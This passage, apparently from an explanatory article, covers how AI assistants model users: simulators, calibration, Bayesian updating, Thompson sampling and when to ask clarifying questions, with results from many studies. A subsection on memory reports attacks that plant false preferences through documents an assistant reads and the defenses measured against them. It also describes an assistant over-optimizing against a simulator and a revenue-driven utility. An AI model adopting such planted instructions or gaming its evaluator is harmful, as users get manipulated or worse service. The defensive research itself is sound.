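The basic test is the model's loss on *held-out* data, meaning conversations left out of training. Ideally these also come from users who aren't in the training data, as they did for UserLM, because otherwise the model may do well by recognizing individuals.

A model is *calibrated* if the reaction follows in about 30 percent of the cases to which it gives a probability of 0.3, and likewise for every other probability. A model can easily achieve this without learning much. In the invented example, where experts accept short answers with probability 0.8 and novices with 0.3, a model that predicts 0.55 for everyone is perfectly calibrated if the two groups are equally large. However, its held-out cross-entropy is 0.69, compared with 0.56 for a model that can tell the groups apart.

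Developers can also use a simulator to estimate the probability of a reaction, by running it many times on the same conversation and counting the replies that contain that reaction. This is slow for rare reactions, because a hundred runs will usually miss one that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 replies.

Test sets can bring back the base-rate problem. In the WildChat conversations that Gemini labeled, 14 percent of the user's turns were critiques, but Naous and colleagues (2026) deliberately raised that share to 37 percent in their test set. By the odds rule, a score that correctly indicated a 50 percent chance of a critique in the test set would indicate about a 22 percent chance in the full log. This figure is approximate because the researchers selected whole conversations, not single turns.

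Ratings by real people are a better check on a simulator's hidden opinions than Gemini's labels. Naous and colleagues took 909 conversations about math tutoring and document writing that human users had rated, and compared those ratings with the simulator's average rating over each conversation. The rank correlation was between 0.38 and 0.40 for the three sizes of their model, and between 0.24 and 0.34 for the role-playing versions. A correlation of 0.4 is useful but leaves most of the differences between conversations unexplained. It also doesn't measure calibration, since it would stay the same if the simulator rated every conversation one point too high.

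The most direct test of a user simulator is to train an assistant with it and see whether people prefer the result. In *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) trained copies of one small assistant by reinforcement learning, changing only the simulator. They then had 283 people work on a piece of writing with two assistants side by side for at least five turns, choosing the better answer each time. The assistant trained with a model role-playing a user won 51 percent of its comparisons with the untrained original, which is no measurable improvement. The assistant trained with a simulator that had learned from real users' messages won 58 percent against the original and 57 percent against the assistant trained with the role-playing model.

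These margins are modest and come from writing tasks. On a benchmark covering more kinds of work, the advantage was largest in creative writing and not statistically significant in math and coding, where success probably depends less on understanding the user. Training with larger role-playing models did not produce better assistants, but training with larger simulators built from real messages did. As those simulators grew from 7 to 32 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), the resulting assistants' win rate over the original rose from 68 to 75 percent.

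Other tests of usefulness have not involved people. When tested with nine unfamiliar simulators, agents that practiced with MIMESIS scored higher on average than agents that practiced with GPT-5.5 (29.5 against 26.1). In another test, graded by Gemini, using the hidden ratings as the reward instead of a separate judge model produced an assistant of about the same quality with less than half the computing.

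### Outputs the log never contained

Held-out conversations come from the same old system as the training data, so a good score on them is evidence only about the kinds of output that system produced. The loss weights each output by how often the old system showed it. If the system never showed an output, the model's prediction for it doesn't affect the loss.

Suppose users accept correct answers with probability 0.8 and wrong ones with probability 0.3, and the old assistant sounded confident when it was right and unsure when it was wrong. A model that predicts acceptance from a confident tone and one that predicts it from correctness will make identical predictions on all of that assistant's data, including the held-out part. The developers can't tell which model they have, however much of this data they collect. If a new assistant always sounds confident but is right half the time, the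 true acceptance rate is 0.55, but the model that relies on tone predicts 0.8.

Choosing outputs by how the user is predicted to respond makes such errors worse. If 100 candidate answers all have a true acceptance rate of 0.5, and the model makes random errors of typically 5 percentage points, the highest prediction will be around 0.63. A policy that always picks the answer with the highest prediction therefore selects partly for the model's errors, and reinforcement learning can search far more than 100 possibilities.

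Suh and colleagues saw something similar. Practice with the role-playing simulator raised the assistant's score with that simulator from 68.5 to 88.5 out of 100, as rated by the judge models. The same assistant gained only 12 points over the original when tested with a simulator trained on real messages, and it showed no measurable gain with people. They warn that even a realistic simulator has to stay realistic as the assistant's behavior changes during training.

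*Controllable User Simulation* (Tennenholtz, Meshi and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a further weakness of simulators that developers can steer. Developers may want to test an assistant on easily frustrated users, for example. To build a simulator for this, they commonly have a language model assign a label such as "frustrated" to each complete conversation in the log, and then train the simulator to write messages that fit the label. But poor answers from the assistant in those conversations may have caused the frustration, and the simulator will then act frustrated however good the new assistant is.

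Their worked example is a shop assistant that can recommend either of two items. Customers buy one item 80 percent of the time when it is recommended, and the other 20 percent. The old assistant recommended each equally often, so half of the logged conversations are labeled "purchase". A simulator that draws its labels from the log will still buy half the time, even when a new assistant always recommends the better item and real customers would buy 80 percent of the time. UserLM could have a mild form of this problem because GPT-4o wrote the goals for UserLM after reading whole conversations, though the goals leave out most of the detail.

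Tennenholtz and colleagues tested this by training simulators on people's conversations with nine versions of a footwear shopping assistant and trying them on four others. One of the new versions was extremely terse. People wrote 11.7 words per message to it and showed negative sentiment 11.9 percent of the time, whereas the standard simulator wrote 25.4 words and was negative 26.8 percent of the time. The most effective remedy was to give the simulator the assistant's written instructions and have it describe the user's current mood and intentions at each turn, using only the conversation up to that point. It then wrote 11.8 words per message and was negative 12.2 percent of the time, compared with 14.1 words and 18.2 percent without the instructions. The four new assistants differed from the nine old ones mainly in the style their instructions prescribed, a much smaller change than reinforcement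 learning against the simulator could produce.

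## Using Bayes' rule to choose among possible outputs

A system can also use a response model learned from many people to adapt to one of them. It usually starts with a set of hypotheses about the user, such as "expert" and "novice", and updates the probability of each one every time the user responds.

It starts from a *prior*, P(k), which is the probability that a new user is of kind k. It also needs a *likelihood*, P(r | k, a), the probability that a user of kind k gives response r to output a. (Both can depend on the context too, which these formulas leave out to stay short.) Once the user has responded, Bayes' rule gives the *posterior*:

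P(k | r, a) = P(r | k, a) × P(k) / Σⱼ P(r | j, a) × P(j)

The sum runs over all kinds of user. This posterior becomes the prior for the next interaction, so the system can work through a long history one response at a time. With h for the history so far, the system then predicts the response to each candidate output by averaging over the kinds of user:

P(r | a, h) = Σₖ P(r | k, a) × P(k | h)

This is the *posterior predictive probability*. Finally, somebody has to give each response a *utility*, U(r), a number for how good that response is. The expected utility of an output is

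EU(a) = Σᵣ P(r | a, h) × U(r)

and the system shows the output with the highest value. If acceptance has utility 1 and everything else 0, expected utility is simply the predicted probability of acceptance.

In the running example, half of the users are experts. Suppose that the assistant shows a short answer first and the user accepts it:

P(expert | accepts) = (0.8 × 0.5) / (0.8 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.5) = 0.73

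The predicted acceptance of another short answer is then 0.73 × 0.8 + 0.27 × 0.3, or about 0.66. The same sums for a long answer, and for a user who rejects the first answer, give:

| | P(expert) | Short answer next | Long answer next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any response | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| After accepting a short answer | 0.73 | 0.66 | 0.57 |
| After rejecting a short answer | 0.22 | 0.41 | 0.52 |

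The assistant stays with short answers after an acceptance and switches to long ones after a rejection. If it does this with every user, users accept the second answer 60 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent for an assistant that learns nothing and 65 percent for one that can identify the experts.

These figures depend on the likelihoods being right. If a user rejects a short answer because it was wrong, and the model has no hypothesis for wrong answers, the rejection will count as evidence that the user is a novice.

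### Borrowing a prior from other users

A new user has no history, so the prior has to come from other users' histories. Developers can estimate it from the log even if nobody has labeled the experts. For example, among users who each saw two short answers, about 30 percent would accept both if everyone had the same 55 percent chance of accepting. If half were experts who accept 80 percent of the time and half were novices who accept 30 percent of the time, 36.5 percent would accept both (0.5 × 0.8² + 0.5 × 0.3²). An excess over 30 percent is therefore a sign that users differ. From longer histories, a program can estimate how many kinds of users there are, how common each kind is and how each responds, by finding the values that make the whole log most probable.

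The prior can also depend on the user's first message. If 80 percent of past users who mentioned command-line options were experts, the assistant can assign a 0.8 probability that a new user who mentions them is an expert, and give a short answer at once. A single rejection would lower that probability to 0.53, so the next answer would still be short. This helps most of these users, but a novice who copied the command from a forum has to reject two answers before the assistant stops giving short ones.

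### Early mistakes and Thompson sampling

Always showing the output with the highest expected utility can prolong an early mistake, even when the assistant applies Bayes' rule correctly, because it may stop showing the outputs that would correct its estimate. One expert in five rejects the first short answer. That rejection lowers the probability of "expert" to 0.22, and the assistant switches to long answers. Experts accept those with probability 0.6 and novices with probability 0.5, so the responses barely distinguish the two groups. Each acceptance multiplies the odds of "expert" by only 1.2, and each rejection multiplies them by 0.8. Such an expert would get more than 60 long answers, on average, before the assistant tried a short one again. If both groups accepted long answers equally often, the assistant would never try a short one again.

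*Thompson sampling* avoids this by choosing each output with the probability that it is the best one, given what the system has learned so far. The system draws one hypothesis at random from the posterior and shows the output that would be best if that hypothesis were true. *A Broader View of Thompson Sampling* (2025) traces the method to Thompson's 1933 proposal for assigning treatments in medical trials, where doctors want to help current patients and also find out which treatment is best.

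After the rejection, the assistant would show a short answer 22 percent of the time. Each acceptance of a short answer multiplies the odds of "expert" by 2.7, so two acceptances would raise the probability from 0.22 to about 0.67. This is worse for novices, because after the rejection 22 percent of their answers are short ones, which they are 20 points less likely to accept. They get fewer short answers as the evidence accumulates, whereas an assistant that picks its answer at random for one user in ten would keep giving them. The developers also know the probability of each choice and can store it in the log as a propensity.

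*A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) compares Thompson sampling with a rule that always chooses the option that currently looks best, using ten thousand simulations with three options. The second rule sometimes kept choosing a poor option indefinitely. Thompson sampling was choosing the best option by the thousandth round in the vast majority of runs.

### Approximations for neural networks

The sums are easy with two kinds of user, but in a neural response model every possible setting of billions of weights is a hypothesis, and nobody can sum over them all. Developers can approximate the posterior with an *ensemble*, a set of perhaps ten models that each learn from a different random resample of the log. *Nearly optimal exploration-exploitation decision thresholds* uses the bootstrap, a resampling method of this kind, when drawing from the posterior is not feasible.

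Suppose all ten models predict that a user will accept a familiar type of answer with probability between 0.53 and 0.57, but their predictions for a new type range from 0.3 to 0.8. Even if the averages are the same, the new type is the one worth trying because the models disagree about it. To approximate Thompson sampling, the system picks one of the ten models at random and follows its predictions for a while. However, the models share a log and a design, so they can make the same mistake. For example, all ten may have learned to rely on a confident tone instead of correctness, in which case their agreement would be misleading.

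An ensemble mainly expresses doubt about how people in general respond. For doubt about one person, developers can use a *variational* approximation, which restricts the posterior to a simple shape. In one task from Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, a simulated user has hidden weights for eight attributes of films, and a program keeps a bell curve for each weight (on a transformed scale). After each response y to a comparison a, it looks for the set of curves q that maximizes

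E_q[log P(y | θ, a)] − KL(q ‖ previous q)

Here θ stands for the user's weights. The first term is larger when the curves favor weights that make the response likely. The second, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the new curves are from the old ones. The curves that best balance the two terms are as close to the exact Bayesian update as their chosen shape allows. The program keeps only an average and a spread for each attribute, so it can't represent the belief that a user probably loves either long films or violent ones but not both.

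### How well language models update

A language model that reads the earlier conversation has no separate posterior, but it could in principle adjust its outputs as if it had one. Qiu, Sha and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested this on a flight-booking task simple enough to solve exactly. Each simulated user gives a weight of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1 to departure time, duration, number of stops and price, and picks the flight with the highest weighted sum. Excluding the user who is indifferent to everything leaves 5⁴ − 1 = 624 possible users. In each of five rounds, the assistant recommends one of three flights and then learns which one the user chose. The exact Bayesian program starts with all 624 users equally probable, rules out those who would have chosen differently after each choice, and recommends the flight with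 the highest weighted sum under the remaining users' average weights.

After each round, Qiu and colleagues measured how often the assistant picked the user's choice in 100 new sets of flights. Guessing would be right 33 percent of the time.

| | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Exact Bayesian program | 58% | 81% |
| People acting as the assistant | 39% | 47% |
| Llama 3 70B, the best untrained model | 45% | 58% |
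| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |

Asking Gemma to reason step by step did not help, and neither did increasing the number of rounds from five to 30. These are old models, and current ones may do better without special training.

The last two rows compare two ways of training. In "oracle teaching", the model imitated an assistant that always recommended the flight the user wanted. In "Bayesian teaching", it imitated the exact Bayesian program, including its wrong guesses. Bayesian teaching worked better for all three models that Qiu and colleagues tried, with final accuracies of 68 to 76 percent, compared with 53 to 62 percent for oracle teaching. This is probably because nobody could work out the correct answer from the conversation in the first rounds, so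 training on that answer doesn't show the model how to reason from the evidence it has. The Bayesian guess always follows from that evidence. Adding random mistakes to the oracle's answers did not have the same benefit, since Gemma reached only 45 percent when the researchers replaced 40 percent of those answers with random wrong ones.

The skill carried over to related tasks. After training on flights alone, Gemma's accuracy rose from 37 to 66 percent in recommending hotels and from 54 to 73 percent in recommending real products from a web shop, a task for which nobody could write down an exact Bayesian solution. Li, Chang and Garcia found less transfer. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model to write out a Bayesian program's estimates before acting on them, and tested it on recommending films, guessing words and working out hidden circuits. On a scale where 0 is the user's favorite unseen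 film and 1 the least liked, its film recommendations improved from 0.50 to 0.10. But training on two of the three tasks barely helped with the third. These tasks have much less in common than booking flights and hotels, so Bayesian teaching may give a model a method for one family of problems rather than a general ability to weigh evidence.

Qiu and colleagues also had 500 people state their preferences and then choose flights. Every assistant did worse with them than with simulated users, because people's choices did not always fit what they had said. The Bayesian-taught models outperformed the exact program, which gives a likelihood of zero to any choice that doesn't fit a hypothesis, so one careless click permanently eliminates the true one. Allowing for a mistake in perhaps one choice in ten would probably have narrowed the gap.

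The untrained models also did well with people from the start, though they did not improve over the rounds. Most people want cheap flights, and a language model has already learned this from its training text. Such a prior works poorly for unusual users. Among simulated users, the untrained Gemma was less accurate the further a user's tastes were from its prior, but this pattern nearly vanished after either kind of teaching.

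A model could imitate Bayesian choices without estimating preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) examined whether Qiu's models do this. They trained simple classifiers to read the user's probable preferences from a model's internal numbers, then used the explicit formula to calculate the best flight from those preferences. For the Bayesian-taught Gemma, the calculated choice matched the exact program's 86 percent of the time, only slightly more often than the model's own choice, which matched 84 percent of the time. For the oracle-taught Gemma, the figures were 78 and 69 percent, so that model contained information about the user that it did not fully use. When the researchers overwrote the internal numbers with those for a different preference, the Bayesian-taught model's recommendations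 changed as they should with 77 percent accuracy. The oracle-taught model's accuracy was 52 percent, close to chance.

### Changed minds and corrupted memories

So far the user has stayed the same. If tastes can change, old evidence should count for less, and a simple way to arrange this is to mix some of the original prior back in before each interaction:

new prior = (1 − c) × posterior + c × original prior

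Here c is the assumed chance that the user has changed since last time. Suppose a long history has brought the probability of "expert" down to 0.001, and the user then learns the software. With c at 0, the user would have to accept eight short answers in a row before "expert" became the more probable hypothesis, compared with five when c is 0.02. The drawback of a higher c is that the assistant also discounts some sound evidence about users who haven't changed.

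A system that assigns a high probability to an outdated preference has no reason to check whether it still holds. *Learning Personalized Agents from Human Feedback* (Liang, Kruk and colleagues, 2026) sketches a proof that an agent's mistakes grow in proportion to the number of interactions if the user's tastes change and nobody corrects the agent after it acts. If the user's correction reveals the right action each time, the agent makes at most one mistake per change. Real users often stay silent, so an agent will usually make more mistakes than that.

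Dey, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty*, tested more recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, on user preferences that become uncertain or change. They first had people choose among replies in 500 dialogues. When the user's preference was well established, 90 percent of choices went to the reply that simply acted on it. When the preference had become uncertain, that share fell to 8.5 percent, and most choices went to replies that asked, checked or offered alternatives. When the user had revised the preference, 6 percent went to the reply that acted on the old one.

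Dey and colleagues then built a benchmark of about 25,000 conversation turns with 250 simulated users. These are the average shares of cases in which eight models took an approach that people had found acceptable:

| State of the preference | Choosing among four replies | Writing a reply |
|---|---|---|
| Established | 90% | 83% |
| Uncertain | 82% | 37% |
| Revised | 84% | 48% |

Picking at random among the four replies would score 50 percent. The models could usually recognize a suitable reply, but when they wrote their own, they mostly kept using the remembered preference. When the researchers told the models which approach to take, they followed it 95 percent of the time. Dey and colleagues also examined the internal signals of four open models. A simple classifier could identify the state of the preference from these signals with 80 percent accuracy, but altering them had no significant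 effect on the replies. As with the oracle-taught Gemma, the models contained the information, but it had little influence on their output.

Adding instructions, examples or an accurate list of the user's preferences to the prompt did not consistently help, and often made models hedge even about settled preferences. Training helped more. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised the open models' average score for written replies from 48 to 55.5 percent, and adding a reward for linking the internal signal to the approach people preferred raised it to 65.5 percent. Language models wrote the conversations and graded the replies, but human annotators largely agreed with the grades.

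Faster updating carries a risk of its own. An assistant with a long-term memory may come across a sentence saying that the user now wants short summaries without code. The user may have changed jobs, or may want this only for meetings, or may be joking. An attacker may also have hidden the sentence in a document that the assistant read. Hossain, Shayoni and Morol (2026), in *CAPTURE*, prove a limit for any rule that considers only how recent the evidence is and through which channel it came:

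rate of accepting false claims + rate of rejecting genuine changes ≥ 1 − δ

The number δ measures how different an attack looks from a genuine change when the attacker imitates genuine changes as well as possible. If the imitation is perfect, δ is zero, and the rule does no better than accepting claims at random.

Their own system uses the whole history. It stores lasting traits, preferences tied to a project and passing goals separately, and its confidence in each fades at a different rate, by half in roughly 69 days, a week and a day and a half respectively if nothing new supports them. It can hold a doubtful claim for two weeks without using it, or ask the user. In 480 test conversations with simulated users, it compared with simpler rules as follows:

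| | Followed genuine changes | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Favor the most recent statement | 86% | 52% |
| Accept only what arrives through the user's channel | 74% | 20% |
| CAPTURE | 84% | 12% |

When attackers could tune their wording against a copy of the system, their success rate rose to 25 percent, close to the 22 percent for the channel rule under similar attack. CAPTURE then had no clear security advantage over the channel rule, but it still followed more genuine changes.

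### The choice of utility

All of these methods improve the system's estimate of the user, but they don't determine how the system uses it. Even well-intentioned choices of utility can favor different outputs. For example, say half of travelers care only about price and half only about speed. An assistant can recommend a very cheap flight, a very fast one, or a compromise that either kind of traveler would value at 0.8 of their favorite. If the cheap and fast flights are worthless to the wrong traveler, the compromise has the highest expected value to the user, 0.8 against 0.5. But no traveler would have chosen it, so an assistant with a utility of 1 for matching the user's choice and 0 otherwise will never recommend it.

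Utility can also depend on things other than the response. Suppose short answers in the running example leave out a warning, and novices who accept one lose some of their work. Give that outcome a utility of −1, any other acceptance 1 and a rejection 0. For a user who has just accepted a short answer, the probability of "expert" is still 0.73, and the expected utilities are:

short: 0.73 × 0.8 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.3 × (−1) = 0.50

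long: 0.73 × 0.6 × 1 + 0.27 × 0.5 × 1 = 0.57

The assistant should now show the long answer, even though the probabilities haven't changed and the user is still more likely to accept the short one. But to make this choice, the developers need to know about the lost work, which a log of acceptances doesn't record.

If the company earns money per message, and a rejected answer leads to three more messages while an accepted one leads to one, the output with the highest utility is the one the user is least likely to accept. Better inference would then make the service worse for its users. With no information about them, the assistant has no basis for choosing between long and short answers, and users accept 55 percent of its answers. If it could identify every user perfectly, it would give experts long answers and novices short ones, and acceptance would fall to 45 percent.

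A partial safeguard is to keep some limits outside the utility. CAPTURE scores each candidate reply on how well it suits the user and how dangerous it is, and discards any reply above a fixed level of danger. Nothing in the system's memory can change that level. When Hossain and colleagues removed the limit, the system followed users' genuine changes 4 points more often, but attempts to elicit harmful output succeeded three times as often. Such a limit rules out some outputs that everyone can agree are dangerous, but it would not stop the assistant that earns money per message, because each of its answers is harmless.

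## Deciding when a question is worth asking

An assistant that learns only from reactions to its answers has to give some people poor answers before its answers improve. An assistant can also ask a question first and use Bayes' rule to learn from the reply. But a question takes time to read and answer, so the assistant needs a way to judge whether it is worth asking.

### Information and its value

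*Expected information gain* is the amount by which a question is expected to reduce uncertainty. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, H = −Σ P log₂ P, which comes out in bits. Two equally likely possibilities have an entropy of 1 bit, and a certainty has an entropy of 0. For a question q about an unknown θ, with possible answers y:

EIG(q) = H(θ) − Σ P(y | q) × H(θ | y), summed over the answers

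In the running example, half of the users are experts, so the assistant starts with 1 bit of uncertainty. Suppose it can ask a question whose answer identifies the user's type correctly 90 percent of the time. Whatever the user says, the assistant will then be 90 percent sure, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so the expected information gain is 0.53 bits.

*Value of information* is the amount by which the answer is expected to improve the choice that follows:

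VoI(q) = Σ P(y | q) × max EU(a | y) − max EU(a)

The sum is the expected utility of the best output once the assistant has heard the user's reply, averaged over the possible replies. The last term is the expected utility of the best output without asking. If an acceptance again counts as 1 and anything else as 0, the assistant can expect 0.55 without asking. If the user's reply indicates an expert, the assistant gives a short answer, which the user accepts with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75. If the reply indicates a novice, it gives a long answer, which the user accepts with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.51. The average is 0.63, so the question is worth 0.63 − 0.55 = 0.08. The assistant should ask it only if the burden on the user is below 0.08 on the same scale.

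| Question | Information gain | Acceptance afterward | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise, 90% reliable | 0.53 bits | 0.63 | 0.08 |
| Expertise, 60% reliable | 0.03 bits | 0.57 | 0.02 |
| Dark or light screen | 1 bit | 0.55 | 0 |

The last row assumes that users split evenly over screen colors and always answer correctly. The assistant would learn a full bit about the user, but nothing that helps it choose between a short and a long answer. Developers could rule out such questions by measuring only information about expertise, but even that can be worthless. Once a user has accepted a short answer, the probability of "expert" is 0.73. The 60 percent question would still yield 0.02 bits about expertise, but a reply that indicated a novice would only lower the probability to 0.64. A short answer would be the better choice whatever the user said, so the question is worth nothing.

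*Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a general version of this rule. A question has no positive information value if the answer would not change the system's beliefs, what it is authorized to do, or how good its possible actions are. Authorization matters because an agent that is 99 percent sure the user wants some old files deleted may still need permission to delete them.

A question about expertise can also be worth at most 0.10, because an assistant that knew every user's type would reach 0.65, which is 0.10 more than it would reach without asking. Decision theorists call this difference expected regret, and *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses it to explain when people ask for clarification and when they just act.

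Value of information, unlike information gain, depends on the stakes. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a program on guessing animals, where a correct guess was worth 1, and on diagnosing diseases, where a correct diagnosis was worth 10. The program estimates the value of information for each candidate question and stops asking when none exceeds a fixed penalty for asking. In 18 of 20 combinations of task and penalty, it did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative. One such alternative kept asking until the model's confidence passed a threshold, which had to be reset for each task.

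*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison between two versions of the same assistant for ambiguous questions. One version maximized information gain, and the other used value of information. With GPT-5.4-mini as the underlying model, their answers were about equally correct, but the information-gain version and a similar rule based on uncertainty asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions as the value-of-information version. The users were simulated, so the tests didn't measure how the extra questions would affect real users' patience.

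An assistant can also learn from users' reactions to its answers, which makes asking less valuable. Suppose the user will see two answers. An assistant that asks the 90 percent question first can expect 1.26 acceptances, while one that starts with a short answer and learns from the reaction can expect 1.15. So the question is worth 0.11 over two answers, less than twice the 0.08 it is worth for one. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant takes this into account. When simulated users could correct a wrong answer, it asked fewer questions and needed fewer questions and corrections in total, while every other method with the same underlying model needed more.

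### Looking more than one question ahead

These calculations assume that the system will ask one question and then act. Suppose a program must guess which of 100 equally likely animals somebody has in mind. It scores 1 point for a correct guess and loses 0.02 points for each question. The best yes-or-no question halves the list, which raises the chance of a correct guess from 1 in 100 to 1 in 50. That adds 0.01 points to the expected score, less than the 0.02 lost by asking, so a program that considers only one question guesses at once and is almost always wrong. But seven such questions would identify the animal, adding 0.99 points to the expected score and losing only 0.14.

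Maximizing information gain works better here, because each halving yields a full bit even when the best guess is still very unlikely to be right. But it can fail in a similar way. Suppose one command works for Windows users with the old version of a program and Mac users with the new one, and a different command works for everyone else. If all four combinations are equally common, neither the operating system nor the version alone gives any information about which command will work, though together they determine it. A program that looked only one question ahead, and counted only information about the right command, would give both questions a score of zero.

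Exact planning would mean working through every question, every answer and every follow-up. With 15 candidate questions and three possible answers to each, there are 45 ways the first exchange can go and more than 90,000 ways the first three can go. This soon becomes impractical if a language model has to revise its beliefs at each step. Most designers therefore have their systems plan only one step ahead and hope the result is good enough. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues call their estimate "myopic" for this reason.

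Reinforcement learning can avoid the calculation, because a system can find good sequences of questions by trial and error. M R, Cherep and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction*, did this for image generation. They took a detailed description of an image, hid some of the details, and had a language model turn the rest into an ordinary short request. The assistant could then question a simulated user who knew the full description but volunteered nothing. Its reward was the share of the hidden details that appeared in its final description. Because the reward came only at the end, a question could be rewarded for making a later question useful. The simulated users also differed in patience, and the assistant could not tell when they would stop answering, which should favor asking about the most important details early.

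M R and colleagues then ran a preregistered study with 76 people and 456 sessions. The training helped people get significantly closer to a reference image, with fewer questions and in less time. This is better evidence than the simulations. But the participants had a picture to match, so they knew the right answers, unlike someone with a vague idea for an image.

### BED-LLM

Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues (2025), in *BED-LLM*, showed how to choose questions by information gain with an ordinary language model and no retraining. The name refers to Bayesian experimental design, the statistical theory of choosing measurements that are likely to be informative. Their main test was the game of 20 Questions, in which each turn has five steps:

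1. The language model lists people, animals or things that could be the answer, aiming for at least 15. The program removes any that conflict with earlier answers and treats the rest as equally likely.
2. The model writes up to 15 candidate questions that should split the list evenly.
3. For each question and each item on the list, the model estimates the probability of every possible answer, and the program calculates the expected information gain.
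4. The program asks the question with the highest gain.
5. It adds the answer to the history and starts again.

The third step uses a different but equivalent formula:

EIG(q) = H(answer) − average of H(answer | θ) over the items θ on the list

In the running example, the two possible replies are equally likely, so the uncertainty about the reply is 1 bit. Even when the user is known to be an expert or a novice, they give the wrong reply one time in ten, which leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty. The difference is 0.53 bits, as before. This version of the calculation is more practical for a language model, which can assign probabilities to "yes" and "no" more reliably than to every possible user.

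Choudhury and colleagues illustrate the calculation with a game in which the program already knows that it is looking for a man born in the 20th century:

| Candidate question | Uncertainty about the answer | Uncertainty if the person were known | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in the 19th century? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

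The answer to the last question is hard to predict, but it would be just as hard if the program knew the man was Barack Obama. Several earlier methods assumed that knowing the person determines every answer. They left out the second column of numbers and so could waste turns on questions like this.

These are the success rates after 20 questions with GPT-4o, over 100 targets in each category:

| | Animals | Celebrities | Things |
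|---|---|---|---|
| Model simply asks questions | 45% | 45% | 34% |
| BED-LLM | 93% | 86% | 64% |
| Without the second column | 88% | 64% | 49% |
| Without removing conflicting items | 25% | 52% | 19% |
| Model picks from the candidate questions | 70% | 50% | 42% |

BED-LLM raised the success rate by an average of 37.4 percentage points across all the models in the study. Much of the benefit came from the simple check in the first step. Language models often fail to take account of information they have just been given. For example, a smaller version of GPT-4o suggested Rosa Parks after being told that the person was male.

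The improvement was smaller when the program had to learn a person's taste in films through five multiple-choice questions. Taste in films is vaguer than a fact such as whether a celebrity is European, and a language model is less able to predict how somebody with a given taste would answer. Language models played the users in both tests. In the film test, their profiles were based on 200 real people's ratings. BED-LLM kept its advantage when a different model gave the answers, which is some reassurance, but two language models probably resemble each other more than either resembles a person. The method is also slow. With one of the models, a hundred animal games took about two and a half hours, compared with 26 minutes for simple prompting.

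### Training a model to ask

BED-LLM repeats its calculations at every turn. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li and colleagues did the calculations in advance and trained a small language model to imitate the results. They used Bayesian programs that recommend films, guess words and work out hidden circuits, and that also choose their questions by expected information gain. They recorded the programs on thousands of synthetic cases, then trained one version of the model to reproduce only the questions and final decisions, and another to also write out the program's beliefs before each question or decision.

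| | Untrained | Questions and decisions only | With written beliefs | Bayesian program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circuits fully worked out | 0% | 92% | 93% | 100% |
| Recommended the user's best film | 3% | 9% | 35% | 41% |
| Average guesses to find the word | 32 | 19 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

Without written beliefs, the model learned to ask fairly good questions about films but not to use the answers. When Li and colleagues applied a Bayesian calculation to the answers the model had collected, they found the best film 31 percent of the time. When they gave the model the Bayesian program's questions and answers instead of its own, it still succeeded only 9 percent of the time. The circuits were easier because each answer was part of the solution.

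The choice of questions mattered too. Models that learned from a program asking random questions found the best film 18 percent of the time rather than 35 percent. Models that learned from a much larger language model worked out no circuits.

The poor transfer between these tasks extends to the choice of questions. After training on films and words, a model's questions about circuits collected enough information to determine the answer in 5 percent of cases, compared with 46 percent for the untrained model. Li and colleagues also trained models directly to rank questions by information gain, but on a new task these models ranked them no better than the untrained one did. A company that trained an assistant this way to ask good questions about flights would have to test it again before relying on its questions about symptoms.

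### Asking a few people on behalf of many

A question can also be worth asking when the answer doesn't help the person who gives it but improves a model that serves everyone. Meta reported in January 2026 that it was using this approach for Reels, the short videos on Facebook. Every day, in a random share of viewing sessions, it shows a one-question survey about a video the person has just watched: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer with a number from 1 to 5.

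Meta weights the answers to correct for who saw the survey and who responded. It then reduces the five-point scale to two categories, which simplifies training and removes some noise. A small model learns to predict the category from the main ranking model's predictions about the viewer's behavior, along with other information about the viewer and the video. It can therefore score videos that no survey has covered. Videos with high scores get a modest boost in the ranking, and those with low scores move down. Meta also uses the scores earlier, when it gathers candidate videos.

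Viewers in the survey said that only 48.3 percent of the videos that the old rules classed as matching their interests actually did. The new model raised this to 63.2 percent, and the share of true matches that it detected rose from 45.4 to 66.1 percent. In a randomized test with more than 10 million users, high survey ratings increased by 5.4 percent and low ones fell by 6.84 percent. Total engagement rose by 5.2 percent.

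The better ratings are partly to be expected, since Meta trained the model on the same survey. The rise in engagement shows the effect went beyond the survey, but it is not evidence that people were better off. Meta also describes the model's output as the probability that a user is satisfied with a video, although the survey asks about interests. Someone anxious about an illness might say frightening videos about it match their interests very well.

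*What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) mentions similar surveys on YouTube and earlier ones on Facebook, including one about whether a post was worth the user's time. Several platforms found that the same prediction model worked better for some types of content than for others, a difference that wouldn't show up in an average like Meta's.

### Tired, careless and newly formed answers

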